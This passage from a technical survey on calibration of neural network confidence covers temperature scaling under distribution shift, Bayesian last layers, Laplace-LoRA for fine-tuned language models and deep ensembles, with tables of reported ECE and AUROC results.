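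The results for ensembles agree with the 2019 benchmark. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction was applied. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data than applying it to the averaged output, but worse calibration on ordinary data. This is probably because averaging the members' probabilities lowers confidence, and a temperature fitted afterwards can raise it again. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because it further lowers confidence that averaging has already lowered. The best results overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, scaling each one on ordinary data and then averaging their predictions.

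The two studies agree that temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data is not enough when the data shift, that ensembles help, and that calibration on ordinary data is a poor basis for choosing a correction for shifted data. The later study adds that pretraining helps and that a very simple change makes temperature scaling more robust, though with a tradeoff.

### Why a correction from one setting carries no guarantee elsewhere

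The confidence a correction produces depends on the error rate in its calibration data. In the simplified two-class case, the fitted confidence is exactly the accuracy on the calibration set, so it is wrong wherever accuracy is different. Zou and colleagues showed the same dependence in a real network by building new calibration sets from ordinary ImageNet photographs, changing only the ratio of misclassified images to correctly classified ones. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images when this ratio was close to the original 0.27, and worse when it was very different. Shifted data usually have a higher error rate, so they need a different temperature.

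Without labels from the new setting, nobody can be sure of the network's error rate there. Suppose a hospital runs a network on 100 new scans and gets a confidence of 0.8 for every answer. The scans and the network's outputs could be identical whether 80 of the answers are right or only 50. A method that uses only the scans, the network and older labelled data must therefore produce the same probabilities in both cases, and they can't be well calibrated in both.

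Recalibrating a model without labels from the new setting requires an assumption about how the data have changed. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) discusses methods that assume the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. These methods compare unlabelled inputs from the new setting with the old ones, then weight each labelled calibration example accordingly. If scans of a certain kind are three times as common at the new hospital as at the old one, each old example of that kind counts three times when fitting the temperature.

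This works only if the old data contain examples of every kind of input in the new setting. If an image resembles nothing in the calibration set, no weighting of the old examples can represent it. The method is therefore least useful for inputs far from the training data. It also has to estimate the weights again for each new setting.

### Estimating the shift without labels

Salvador and colleagues proposed using artificially corrupted images in place of the missing labelled data. They corrupt the calibration images at several strengths, keep the known labels, and fit a temperature for each strength. When unlabelled images arrive from a new setting, they find the strength at which the network's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the new images, and use the temperature for that strength. For example, if a network is as confident on average on a batch of distorted photographs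 as on moderately pixelated ones, it would get the temperature for moderate pixelation. The method assumes that equal average confidence implies similar accuracy, even when the causes of the shift are different.

Zou and colleagues also rely on average confidence. They fit one correction on ordinary calibration data and another on a deliberately difficult selection with ten wrong answers for every right one, then blend the two. The weight on the ordinary correction is the average confidence on the new data divided by the average confidence on the calibration data. The table shows the ECE of their 152-layer network on shifted versions of ImageNet.

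| Test images | No correction | Temperature scaling | With blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.179 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| Sketches | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| Photographs selected for difficulty | 0.509 | 0.426 | 0.381 |

Blending helped on all four, without noticeably worse results on ordinary images. However, both methods detect a shift through the same confidence they are meant to correct. In the invented example at the start of this section, confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.80, so the ordinary correction would keep a weight of 0.89 even though accuracy had fallen to 0.55. If confidence did not fall at all, the weight would stay at 1 and the network would get no extra correction when it needed it most. The photographs selected for difficulty come closest to this case, and blending removed only about a tenth of the remaining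 error on them.

### Results from medicine and sensors in 2026

Recent tests outside standard photograph collections mostly confirm that a temperature fitted in one setting does little to improve calibration in another. In the satellite tests, Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean images and applied it under the third level of cloud. The average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. A probabilistic last layer made predictions more cautious, which roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

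Ensembles helped only partly in these tests, and for one encoder they made ECE worse at the highest level of cloud. This is weak evidence against ensembles in general, because the five members were simple classifiers that shared the same frozen features and so could differ much less than networks trained separately from scratch.

*Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun, 2026) reports on classifiers that were trained to detect cancer on digitised films from the United States, then tested on images from China, India and the United Kingdom. ECE reached 0.40 for one model on the Chinese images and 0.45 for another on the British images. Temperature scaling fitted on the American images lowered ECE by only 0.01 to 0.05, and in the worst cases ECE stayed at 0.30 or more.

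The networks also lost much of their ability to detect cancer. The network that did best on the American images, a 50-layer residual network, had an AUROC of 86.7% on them but 54.7% on the Indian images, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two models pretrained on mammograms did somewhat better than this network on some of the foreign sets, but no model was good enough to use without local testing.

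Differences in how common the disease is also make calibration harder. Cancers made up 40% of the American images, 70% of the Chinese ones and 16% of the British ones. A network that ranks patients equally well everywhere should still give higher probabilities of cancer where cancer is more common. Temperature scaling can't make this adjustment when there are only two classes, because it moves all the probabilities towards one half or all of them away from it. Scanners, patients and labelling methods also differed between the four countries, so Gabbualoy and colleagues couldn't tell how much each factor contributed.

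The direction of the error can also differ between hospitals. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. Its developers fitted one temperature on their own data and applied it unchanged to three outside patient groups. For the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk, the model predicted too few deaths in the original group and one outside group, and too many in the other two. Making the model more cautious everywhere would not correct both errors.

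Temperature scaling sometimes helps more in a new setting than in the old one. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* (2026) found larger improvements on images from outside sources than on internal test images. This fits the 2019 figures, where temperature scaling reduced ECE by a larger absolute amount when there was more overconfidence to remove, though a large reduction can still leave a large error.

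Labelled data from the new conditions make a much bigger difference. *Reconstruction Fidelity and Confidence Reliability in Overlapped Radiation-Detector Pulse Analysis* (2026) tested a network on detector signals under five kinds of simulated disturbance, where its accuracy was 61%. A temperature fitted on normal signals left ECE at 0.37, while one fitted on labelled signals with a representative disturbance reduced it to 0.11. Gabbualoy and colleagues recommend that each hospital recalibrate on its own labelled images before using such a model, though they note that many hospitals with few resources have neither the labels nor the staff to do it.

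## How far does a Bayesian last layer repair the problem?

A Bayesian last layer gives the last layer's weights a probability distribution instead of single values and leaves the earlier layers as they are. Unlike temperature scaling, it divides each input's logits by a different number, which is larger when the training data leave more doubt about the weights that the input relies on. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that with two classes, this makes a ReLU network's confidence level off below 1 as an input grows, instead of tending to 1, though the level it reaches can still be very high.

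### Averaging over possible weights

With two classes, softmax depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the last layer needs only one list of weights, w. The gap is wᵀφ, the sum of the features φ, each multiplied by its weight. An ordinary network uses one trained value for each weight. A Bayesian last layer uses a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over the weights, with mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much each weight could vary and how the weights vary together. The gap then also has a Gaussian distribution, with mean m = μᵀφ and variance v = φᵀΣφ.

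The network's prediction is the average of the probabilities for these possible gaps. A gap of exactly 4 gives a confidence of 0.98. Averaging lowers this confidence because the probability can rise by at most 0.02 but can fall much further. If the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 8, its mean is still 4, but the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9997, and their average is 0.75.

For a Gaussian gap, this average has no exact formula, but a standard approximation comes close. The curve that turns a gap into a probability has almost the same shape as a stretched cumulative Gaussian curve, whose average over another Gaussian does have an exact formula. Swapping one curve for the other, averaging, and swapping back gives

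confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)), where z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

If the variance v is zero, the square root equals 1 and the formula gives the ordinary confidence. Otherwise, the square root acts as a temperature that depends on the input. Because it is always positive, z has the same sign as m, so with two classes the correction changes neither the predicted class nor the accuracy.

### Where the variance comes from

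The Laplace approximation estimates Σ from a network that has already finished training. Training with weight decay amounts to searching for the most probable weights, given the data and a prior assumption that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ₀². The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the logarithm of this probability falls away from its peak, then uses the Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature there. If the fall is sharp, even a small change to the weights would fit the data noticeably worse, so the variance is small. The result is

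Σ = (I/σ₀² + H)^(−1),

where I is the identity matrix and H is the curvature that comes from the training examples.

With a single feature, each example adds φ²p(1 − p) to H, where p is the predicted probability. An example with a feature value of 1 and a probability of 0.88 adds about 0.106. If the prior variance is 100, ten such examples reduce the variance of the weight to 0.94, and a thousand reduce it to 0.0095. The weight on a feature that the training examples never activate keeps its variance of 100.

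Overconfidence in the original network reduces how much each example adds to H. At a feature value of 1, an example with a confidence of 0.99999 adds only 0.00001, so 50,000 such examples add about as much as five of the examples above. In a saturated network, the choice of prior variance can therefore matter more than the data.

Variance of this kind also appears in non-Bayesian guarantees. In *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) studied networks that predict a number and are trained with squared error and weight decay. They bounded the part of the prediction error caused by noise in the training labels. The bound widens as an input becomes less like the training data in the network's implicit features, but it leaves out bias, the error that would remain if the noise averaged out. For the ReLU network that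 learned x² and continued in a straight line beyond its data, the variance accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope but not for the error from the true curve bending away from it.

### Why confidence stops short of 1

In the last region on a ray, the features equal the scaling factor α times a fixed vector u, plus constants, so the mean gap m grows in proportion to α. The variance v is quadratic in the features, so it grows like α² and its square root grows like α. The numerator and denominator of z therefore grow at the same rate, and their ratio approaches |μᵀu| / √(π uᵀΣu / 8).

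The table works this out for one feature with a mean weight of 2.

| Feature value | Ordinary network | Weight variance 1 | Weight variance 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Raising the variance from 1 to 25 lowers the far limit of confidence from 0.96 to 0.65, but it also lowers confidence at a feature value of 1 from 0.84 to 0.65. The network becomes almost equally unsure everywhere, even where its training examples may justify more confidence.

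Confidence never falls as the feature grows, whichever variance is used. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that moving an input farther out along a ray also never lowers the confidence of any ReLU network without bias terms, once the ray has entered the network's last region. A distant input can still get lower confidence than a familiar one, but only if its features point in a direction where the weights are more uncertain relative to their means.

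A large training set can also bring the limit back towards 1. With the thousand examples above, the weight's variance is 0.0095, and the limit differs from 1 by less than a trillionth. The theorem still holds, but the repair has no practical effect in that direction. The theorem's general bound depends on the smallest variance in any direction of the feature space, so one well-determined direction is enough to make the bound weak.

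### Tests on noise

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the two-class theorem on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. They created far-away inputs by multiplying images of uniform random noise by 100. The table gives average confidence before and after applying the Laplace approximation to the last layer.

| Two classes from | Test images | Scaled-up noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% → 79.4% | 100.0% → 67.5% |
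| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% → 76.4% | 98.9% → 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% → 80.7% | 98.8% → 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% → 66.7% | 100.0% → 53.5% |

With a Bayesian last layer, confidence on noise fell almost to the ideal of 50% on three of the four pairs. Temperature scaling left it at 96% or more on all four. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling noise from test images rose from 11.3% to 99.5% with the Bayesian last layer.

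The repair also lowered confidence on real test images by about 20 points or more. The formula leaves accuracy unchanged, so if the CIFAR-10 network's original confidence of 96.3% roughly matched its accuracy, the repaired network is underconfident by about 20 points. The one-feature example had the same trade-off.

The choice of prior variance also favours the method in this test. Kristiadi and colleagues looked for a value that kept predictions good on held-out images and spread out the probabilities on images of uniform noise. The test used the same kind of noise, scaled up. They included noise in the tuning because tuning on held-out images alone ignores inputs far from the data. But the results measure only how well the method handles a type of input it was tuned for, and other strange inputs could be harder.

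They also tried networks with all the classes of each dataset, which the theorem doesn't cover, and multiplied the noise by 2,000. The last column gives the AUROC for ordinary unfamiliar images: clothing for MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN, and house numbers for the other two.

| Training set | Test images | Scaled-up noise | AUROC on ordinary unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% → 98.4% | 100.0% → 99.9% | 97.4% → 98.2% |
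| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% → 92.8% | 98.7% → 17.4% | 95.8% → 96.4% |
| SVHN | 98.5% → 93.2% | 98.7% → 27.5% | 95.4% → 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% → 74.6% | 99.5% → 5.9% | 78.8% → 80.4% |

On MNIST, the Bayesian last layer barely helped, leaving the network 99.9% confident about noise. A Laplace approximation covering every layer reduced this to 55.6%, so earlier layers can matter. But on the other three datasets, the last-layer version gave much lower confidence on noise than either of the two all-layer versions. It also took only 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 100 to 151 seconds for the all-layer versions and 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network.

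The gains were small in the last column, which matters more for everyday use. On house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose by only 0.6 points, so the repair mostly lowered confidence without much improving the ranking of ordinary inputs. This is unsurprising because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and the ordinary network already gave most house numbers lower confidence than its own test images.

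### Adding infinitely many features

Confidence approaches a constant limit because the standard deviation of the logits grows only as fast as their mean. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) make the standard deviation grow faster by adding infinitely many ReLU features, which switch on one after another with distance from the origin. The weights on these features have a mean of zero, so they add uncertainty without changing the average logits.

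In one dimension, a feature that switches on at position c has the value x − c beyond that point, and its uncertain weight contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². Adding up these contributions for all the switching points between 0 and x gives a total variance that grows like x³. The denominator of z therefore grows like x^1.5, while the mean grows only like x. Their ratio shrinks like 1/√x, so confidence falls to one half. Using similar approximations, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that for any number of classes C, every class's probability tends to 1/C.

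In the one-feature example with a weight variance of 1, suppose the added features contribute a variance of 0.01x³. Confidence rises from 0.84 at x = 1 to 0.95 at x = 10, then falls to 0.91 at x = 100, 0.72 at x = 1,000 and 0.58 at x = 10,000. Having the right limit doesn't prevent overconfidence if confidence approaches it this slowly. A larger contribution would make confidence start to fall nearer the data, but would also lower it on familiar inputs.

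The method assumes that the training data lie near the origin, which engineers can arrange by shifting and rescaling the inputs. The added variance is negligible there, so the method needs no retraining. In tests on scaled-up images from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Kristiadi and colleagues found that confidence fell to an even split across the classes at fairly small scaling factors. With an ordinary Bayesian last layer, confidence on MNIST stayed well above the even split of 10%.

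Added features of this kind have little effect on ordinary unfamiliar images, because those images are no farther from the origin than familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also added them to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may stand out more. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary Bayesian last layer accepted 29.8% of unfamiliar images. The extension reduced this to 24.2% when they tuned it partly on smoothed noise, but only to 29.6% when they tuned it on familiar images alone. On MNIST, both versions reduced the rate from 24.8% to under 4%. Tuning on noise made ECE on familiar images slightly worse. Tuning on more realistic unfamiliar images reduced the acceptance of unfamiliar images further, but also made ECE worse.

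### When fuller averaging makes predictions worse

A Bayesian last layer is a substitute for averaging over the weights of the whole network, and it takes much less computation. The full average doesn't always help. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that it can do serious harm. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws many sets of weights from something very close to the true distribution but takes far too much computation for normal use. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that one run on CIFAR-10 needed as much computation as over 60 million passes through the training data in ordinary training.

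With a 20-layer residual network, this averaging was more than 5 points more accurate than ordinary training on normal CIFAR-10 test images, but on the most heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training. However, in the earlier paper, its confidence separated unfamiliar images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 88.1%, slightly better than the 85.3% of an ensemble of 50 networks.

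Izmailov and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to weights that the training data don't constrain. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights on them have no effect during training, and each draw picks them at random from the prior. If noise later brightens the corners, these weights send random signals through the network. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks the unused weights towards zero, so the corners have little effect on the output. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation that new inputs don't. A prior with little variance in the directions that the training data don't constrain greatly reduced the loss in most of their tests, but didn't eliminate it.

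This objection mostly doesn't apply to a Bayesian last layer. Izmailov and colleagues note that models that are linear in their weights typically avoid the problem, because the average prediction equals the prediction from the most probable weights. Suppose a feature was zero for every training example, so its last-layer weight has a mean of zero and the full prior variance. If an unfamiliar image activates that feature, the mean gap m doesn't change, but the variance v rises, which usefully lowers confidence. A random weight like this in an earlier layer would have damaged the features themselves.

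Their result weakens the common argument that Bayesian last layers must work because they approximate an ideal method. The ideal method can do worse than ordinary training on shifted data, so the approximation has to be tested directly. Not all of these tests are encouraging. Ovadia and colleagues found that last-layer variational inference did no better than a standard network on shifted photographs.

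### Learning the variance during training

Variational methods learn the distribution of the weights during training instead of estimating it afterwards. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) showed how to do this for the last layer without drawing random weights at each step. Their loss resembles cross-entropy but adds half of each logit's variance to that logit in the sum over classes. Uncertain weights therefore raise the loss, which pushes the variances down. A second term penalises distributions that differ from the prior, which keeps the variances from vanishing. This term has less effect as the training set grows.

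They compared the method with ordinary training and with a last-layer Laplace approximation, using a 28-layer residual network.

| Training set | Last layer | ECE | AUROC on house numbers | AUROC on the other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.028 | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 0.010 | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational | 0.022 | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.107 | 79.9% | 79.5% |
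| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.210 | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Variational | 0.040 | 84.9% | 79.1% |

The Laplace approximation had the lowest ECE of the three on CIFAR-10 but nearly doubled ECE on CIFAR-100, probably because it made an overconfident network underconfident. The variational layer improved calibration on both datasets. Both methods helped somewhat when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but made little difference when they came from the other CIFAR dataset, whose photographs look similar.

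Harrison and colleagues also tried a version that models each class as a Gaussian cluster of features and scores an input by how well it fits the clusters. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 80.4%, compared with 89.3% for the ordinary network, even though it should handle unfamiliar inputs better because it gives a low score to any input far from every cluster. They explain that nothing in training guarantees that the learned clusters match where the features lie.

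Variational last layers are now a standard option. *probly* (2026) includes them in a software toolkit for measuring uncertainty and uses them on datasets as large as ImageNet. At that size, the layer stores a variance for each weight but no covariances between weights. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, a full covariance matrix for each class would need about 2.1 billion numbers in total, while the variances alone need about 2 million. Without the covariances, the model cannot represent correlated uncertainty between weights.

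### What the last layer cannot see

A Bayesian last layer cannot correct feature overlap, because it gives inputs with the same features the same mean m and variance v. Feature overlap seemed to account for most of the detection errors on colour photographs in Pearce and colleagues' tests.

The variance v is also a poor measure of distance from the training data. Because v is quadratic in the features, halving the features divides it by four, so an unfamiliar image that produces weak features gets a small variance. Halfway between the features of two training examples, v is also never larger than the average of its values at the two examples, so an input in a wide gap between two clusters of training data may get no more variance than the clusters themselves.

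*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) makes a related criticism of variational last layers. A classifier with such a layer can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features, and the paper argues that it can't properly forecast uncertainty where data are sparse. It adds that a Gaussian distribution over outputs can't be lopsided or represent cases where extreme values are fairly common.

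These limits would matter less if uncertainty about the earlier layers added little in practice. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared two approximations that treat a trained network as linear in its weights, one using only the last layer's weights and the other using all of them. In the paper's theory, which covers very wide networks with random weights, using all the weights helps only when there are many more training examples than units in a layer. In the experiments, this advantage disappeared after training. The two versions measured uncertainty about equally well on regression, classification and language tasks, and the last-layer version often rivalled ensembles while using much less computation.

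Wilson and colleagues suggest that a network's uncertainty is more about how to use its features than about the features themselves. Their experiments are good evidence that the full linear version isn't worth the extra computation. They are weaker evidence that the features are adequate, because both the last-layer and full linear versions start from the same trained network and cover only small changes to it, not the quite different features it might have learned from another random start.

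### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset often makes it overconfident, and the small dataset leaves the new weights uncertain. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

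Laplace-LoRA, a method by Yang and colleagues, fine-tunes the model as usual and then estimates a distribution over the corrections to its weights. LLaMA2-7B has 7 billion weights and about 6 million correction weights. A full covariance for the correction weights would have 36 trillion entries, so the method ignores links between layers and approximates the curvature within each layer by a product of smaller matrices. It considerably improved calibration on six tests of common-sense reasoning and also helped on questions from outside the fine-tuning data. The prior variance can be set from the training data alone, without held-out examples or noise. This is useful when data are scarce, but it gives no direct control over confidence far from the training data.

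Laplace-LoRA estimates uncertainty in corrections throughout the network, so its results don't show that a Bayesian last layer would be enough. It also loses some of the simplicity of a last-layer method. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Laplace-LoRA needs a lot of memory and must compute gradients through the model for every prediction. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning, and reports good calibration under distribution shift in tests on models with up to 30 billion weights. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies similar curvature approximations to a fixed model without fine-tuning any corrections.

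Harrison and colleagues tested the last layer alone by training small classifiers on features from the language model OPT-175B to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With between 10 and 1,000 training reviews, variational last layers had a clearly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than an ordinary small network. The test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so this result applies to scarce data, not unfamiliar inputs.

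One experiment suggests that treating only the last layer could miss a lot in language models. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) applied a Laplace-style method to layers throughout a fine-tuned model, then left out one quarter of the layers at a time. Leaving out the earliest quarter harmed calibration most. The result conflicts with Wilson and colleagues' finding that the last layer is usually enough, but that experiment used a single question-answering dataset, and Wilson and colleagues' comparison covered many more tasks.

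## Why do ensembles help, and when do they fail?

A Bayesian last layer uses a single set of learned features, so it cannot represent uncertainty about those features. A deep ensemble represents some of this uncertainty because it consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts, each with its own features. The ensemble averages the networks' probabilities, which lowers confidence where the networks disagree but does not correct mistakes they all make.

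### Training and averaging

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train five networks by default, each on the whole training set with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. Each network starts from different random weights and gets the examples in a different order. Optionally, they also train each network on examples slightly altered to raise its loss. Many older ensemble methods instead train each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Resampling made these neural networks worse.

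On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. Going from one network to five therefore gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement from using ten.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units each on MNIST digits, then showed them images of letters. As the researchers added networks to the ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probabilities stayed low on digits but rose on letters. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

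### Why the members disagree

Training constrains a network's outputs only on the training examples. Many settings of the weights fit those examples about equally well but give different outputs elsewhere, and the random initial weights largely determine which setting training reaches.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10. When two networks were trained from different random starts, their weights, treated as vectors, were almost at right angles, and their predictions differed far more than those of successive versions from one training run. The paper also measured disagreement on images of house numbers, using a score that is zero when all the versions give the same probabilities.

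| How the versions were obtained | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random changes to one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian fitted to recent weights, with main correlations | 0.087 |
| Gaussian fitted to recent weights, without correlations | 0.034 |

Methods that explore the weights around one trained network therefore miss most of the disagreement between separate runs.

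Averaging lowers confidence when the networks in an ensemble disagree. Suppose each of three networks gives 0.9 to one of three classes and 0.05 to each of the others. If they all favour the same class, the averaged confidence is 0.9. If each favours a different class, every class gets one third. The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, because no member gives any class more than its own top probability.

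### The limit far from the data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues lets us deduce how confident an ensemble of ReLU networks becomes on scaled-up inputs, though the experiments above do not test this deduction. The theorem applies to each member along almost any ray, so it applies to all of them at once along almost any ray. Each member's confidence tends to 1 for some class, and its other probabilities tend to 0. The averaged probability of each class then tends to the share of members that predict it, and the ensemble's confidence tends to the largest share. If five members split three to two, the ensemble's confidence tends to 0.6, and if all five agree, it tends to 1. This fits the proof by Ulmer and Cinà that an ensemble's uncertainty settles at a fixed level.

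The number of members limits how low the final confidence can go. With two classes, five members can't split evenly, so the final confidence approaches 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With ten classes, the lowest value it can approach is 0.2, twice the 0.1 of an even split.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove overconfidence caused by a bias the members share. If 90% of random starts lead to class A along some ray, the confidence of a very large ensemble approaches about 0.9 far along that ray. For the classifier that separates adults from ten-year-olds by height, almost every random start would probably continue the same trend and classify a person 20 metres tall as an adult, so an ensemble of any size would be almost certain too.

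The result also depends on averaging probabilities. Some ensembles instead average the logits and then apply softmax. An average of affine functions is affine, so this kind of ensemble behaves like one large ReLU network. Unless the averaged slopes tie, its confidence tends to 1 even when its members disagree.

### Would one larger network do as well?

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single larger network can provide the same benefits. The paper measures uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, and splits an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the disagreement between them. For example, if one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each network has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their averaged prediction has an uncertainty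 of 0.5, so disagreement adds 0.32.

One study tested ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and shifted versions of both. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images. But among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, they disagreed nearly as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones. Their disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond their individual uncertainty.

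Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (summed over classes) of about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. Both also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. The researchers conclude that disagreement among the ensemble's members largely predicts how much a bigger network would help.

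This result seems to conflict with the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues, where doubling a network's filters did not match an ensemble under strong corruption. The two results are compatible because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that performed as well as the ensemble on ordinary images, and adding filters doesn't always produce such a network. They note that training one can be difficult, and they still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve predictions. The shifted images Abe and colleagues tested also all belonged to known classes. As inputs are scaled up, a single ReLU network of any width approaches certainty, but an ensemble does not if its members predict different classes.

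*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) supports the argument with a proof about simplified networks. These networks predict a number, have more random features than training examples, and train only the last layer. Without weight decay, an infinite ensemble of them makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance between members measures how far a typical member is from that wide network, and this distance is not a usual measure of uncertainty. Real networks also learn their features, so the proof applies to them only by analogy.

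*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) found that disagreement also shrank as simple networks trained on MNIST got wider, even though their accuracy stayed stable. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages many smaller ones internally. However, the AUROC for separating digits from clothing rose slightly with width, so disagreement still ranked inputs at least as well.

On larger image sets, disagreement among an ensemble's members can be a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this on ImageNet-scale data, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On some datasets, 30–40% more unfamiliar images passed with disagreement than with the entropy of a single network. They agree that ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks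 do, but attribute this to combining several different detectors. They got better results by averaging the members' detection scores.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) replies to Abe and colleagues by measuring how much averaging lowers the loss of language models of different sizes. According to its fitted curves, making the members ten times larger reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and reduces the avoidable error that remains after averaging by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error as the members get larger, and at some size an ensemble should beat a single model with the same total number of weights. This is mainly a prediction, because the larger single model still had the lower loss in most of the tests. Ensembles did overtake larger models on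 some specialised data, including chess games and mathematical proofs.

### When averaging makes a model underconfident

Averaging lowers confidence even when the members were not overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) showed the consequences on CIFAR-100.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
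| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% |

The scaled networks are right 70.8% of the time and fairly well calibrated, so their average confidence must be close to 71%. The ensemble's confidence can't be higher than that, but its accuracy is 78.4%, which alone makes it underconfident by roughly 7 points. Disagreement probably lowers its confidence further, to about 65%, which would account for the rest of the 13.2%.

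*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves a general version of this result. If every member's confidence matches its accuracy, and the ensemble's does too, then the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member. An ensemble that improves accuracy therefore needs either overconfident members or a correction after averaging.

Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature. In their experiments this temperature was always below 1, so it raised confidence. That increase helps on familiar data but could do harm farther away. If five members split three to two on an input as it is scaled up, the ensemble's confidence approaches 0.6, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise that limit to 0.69.

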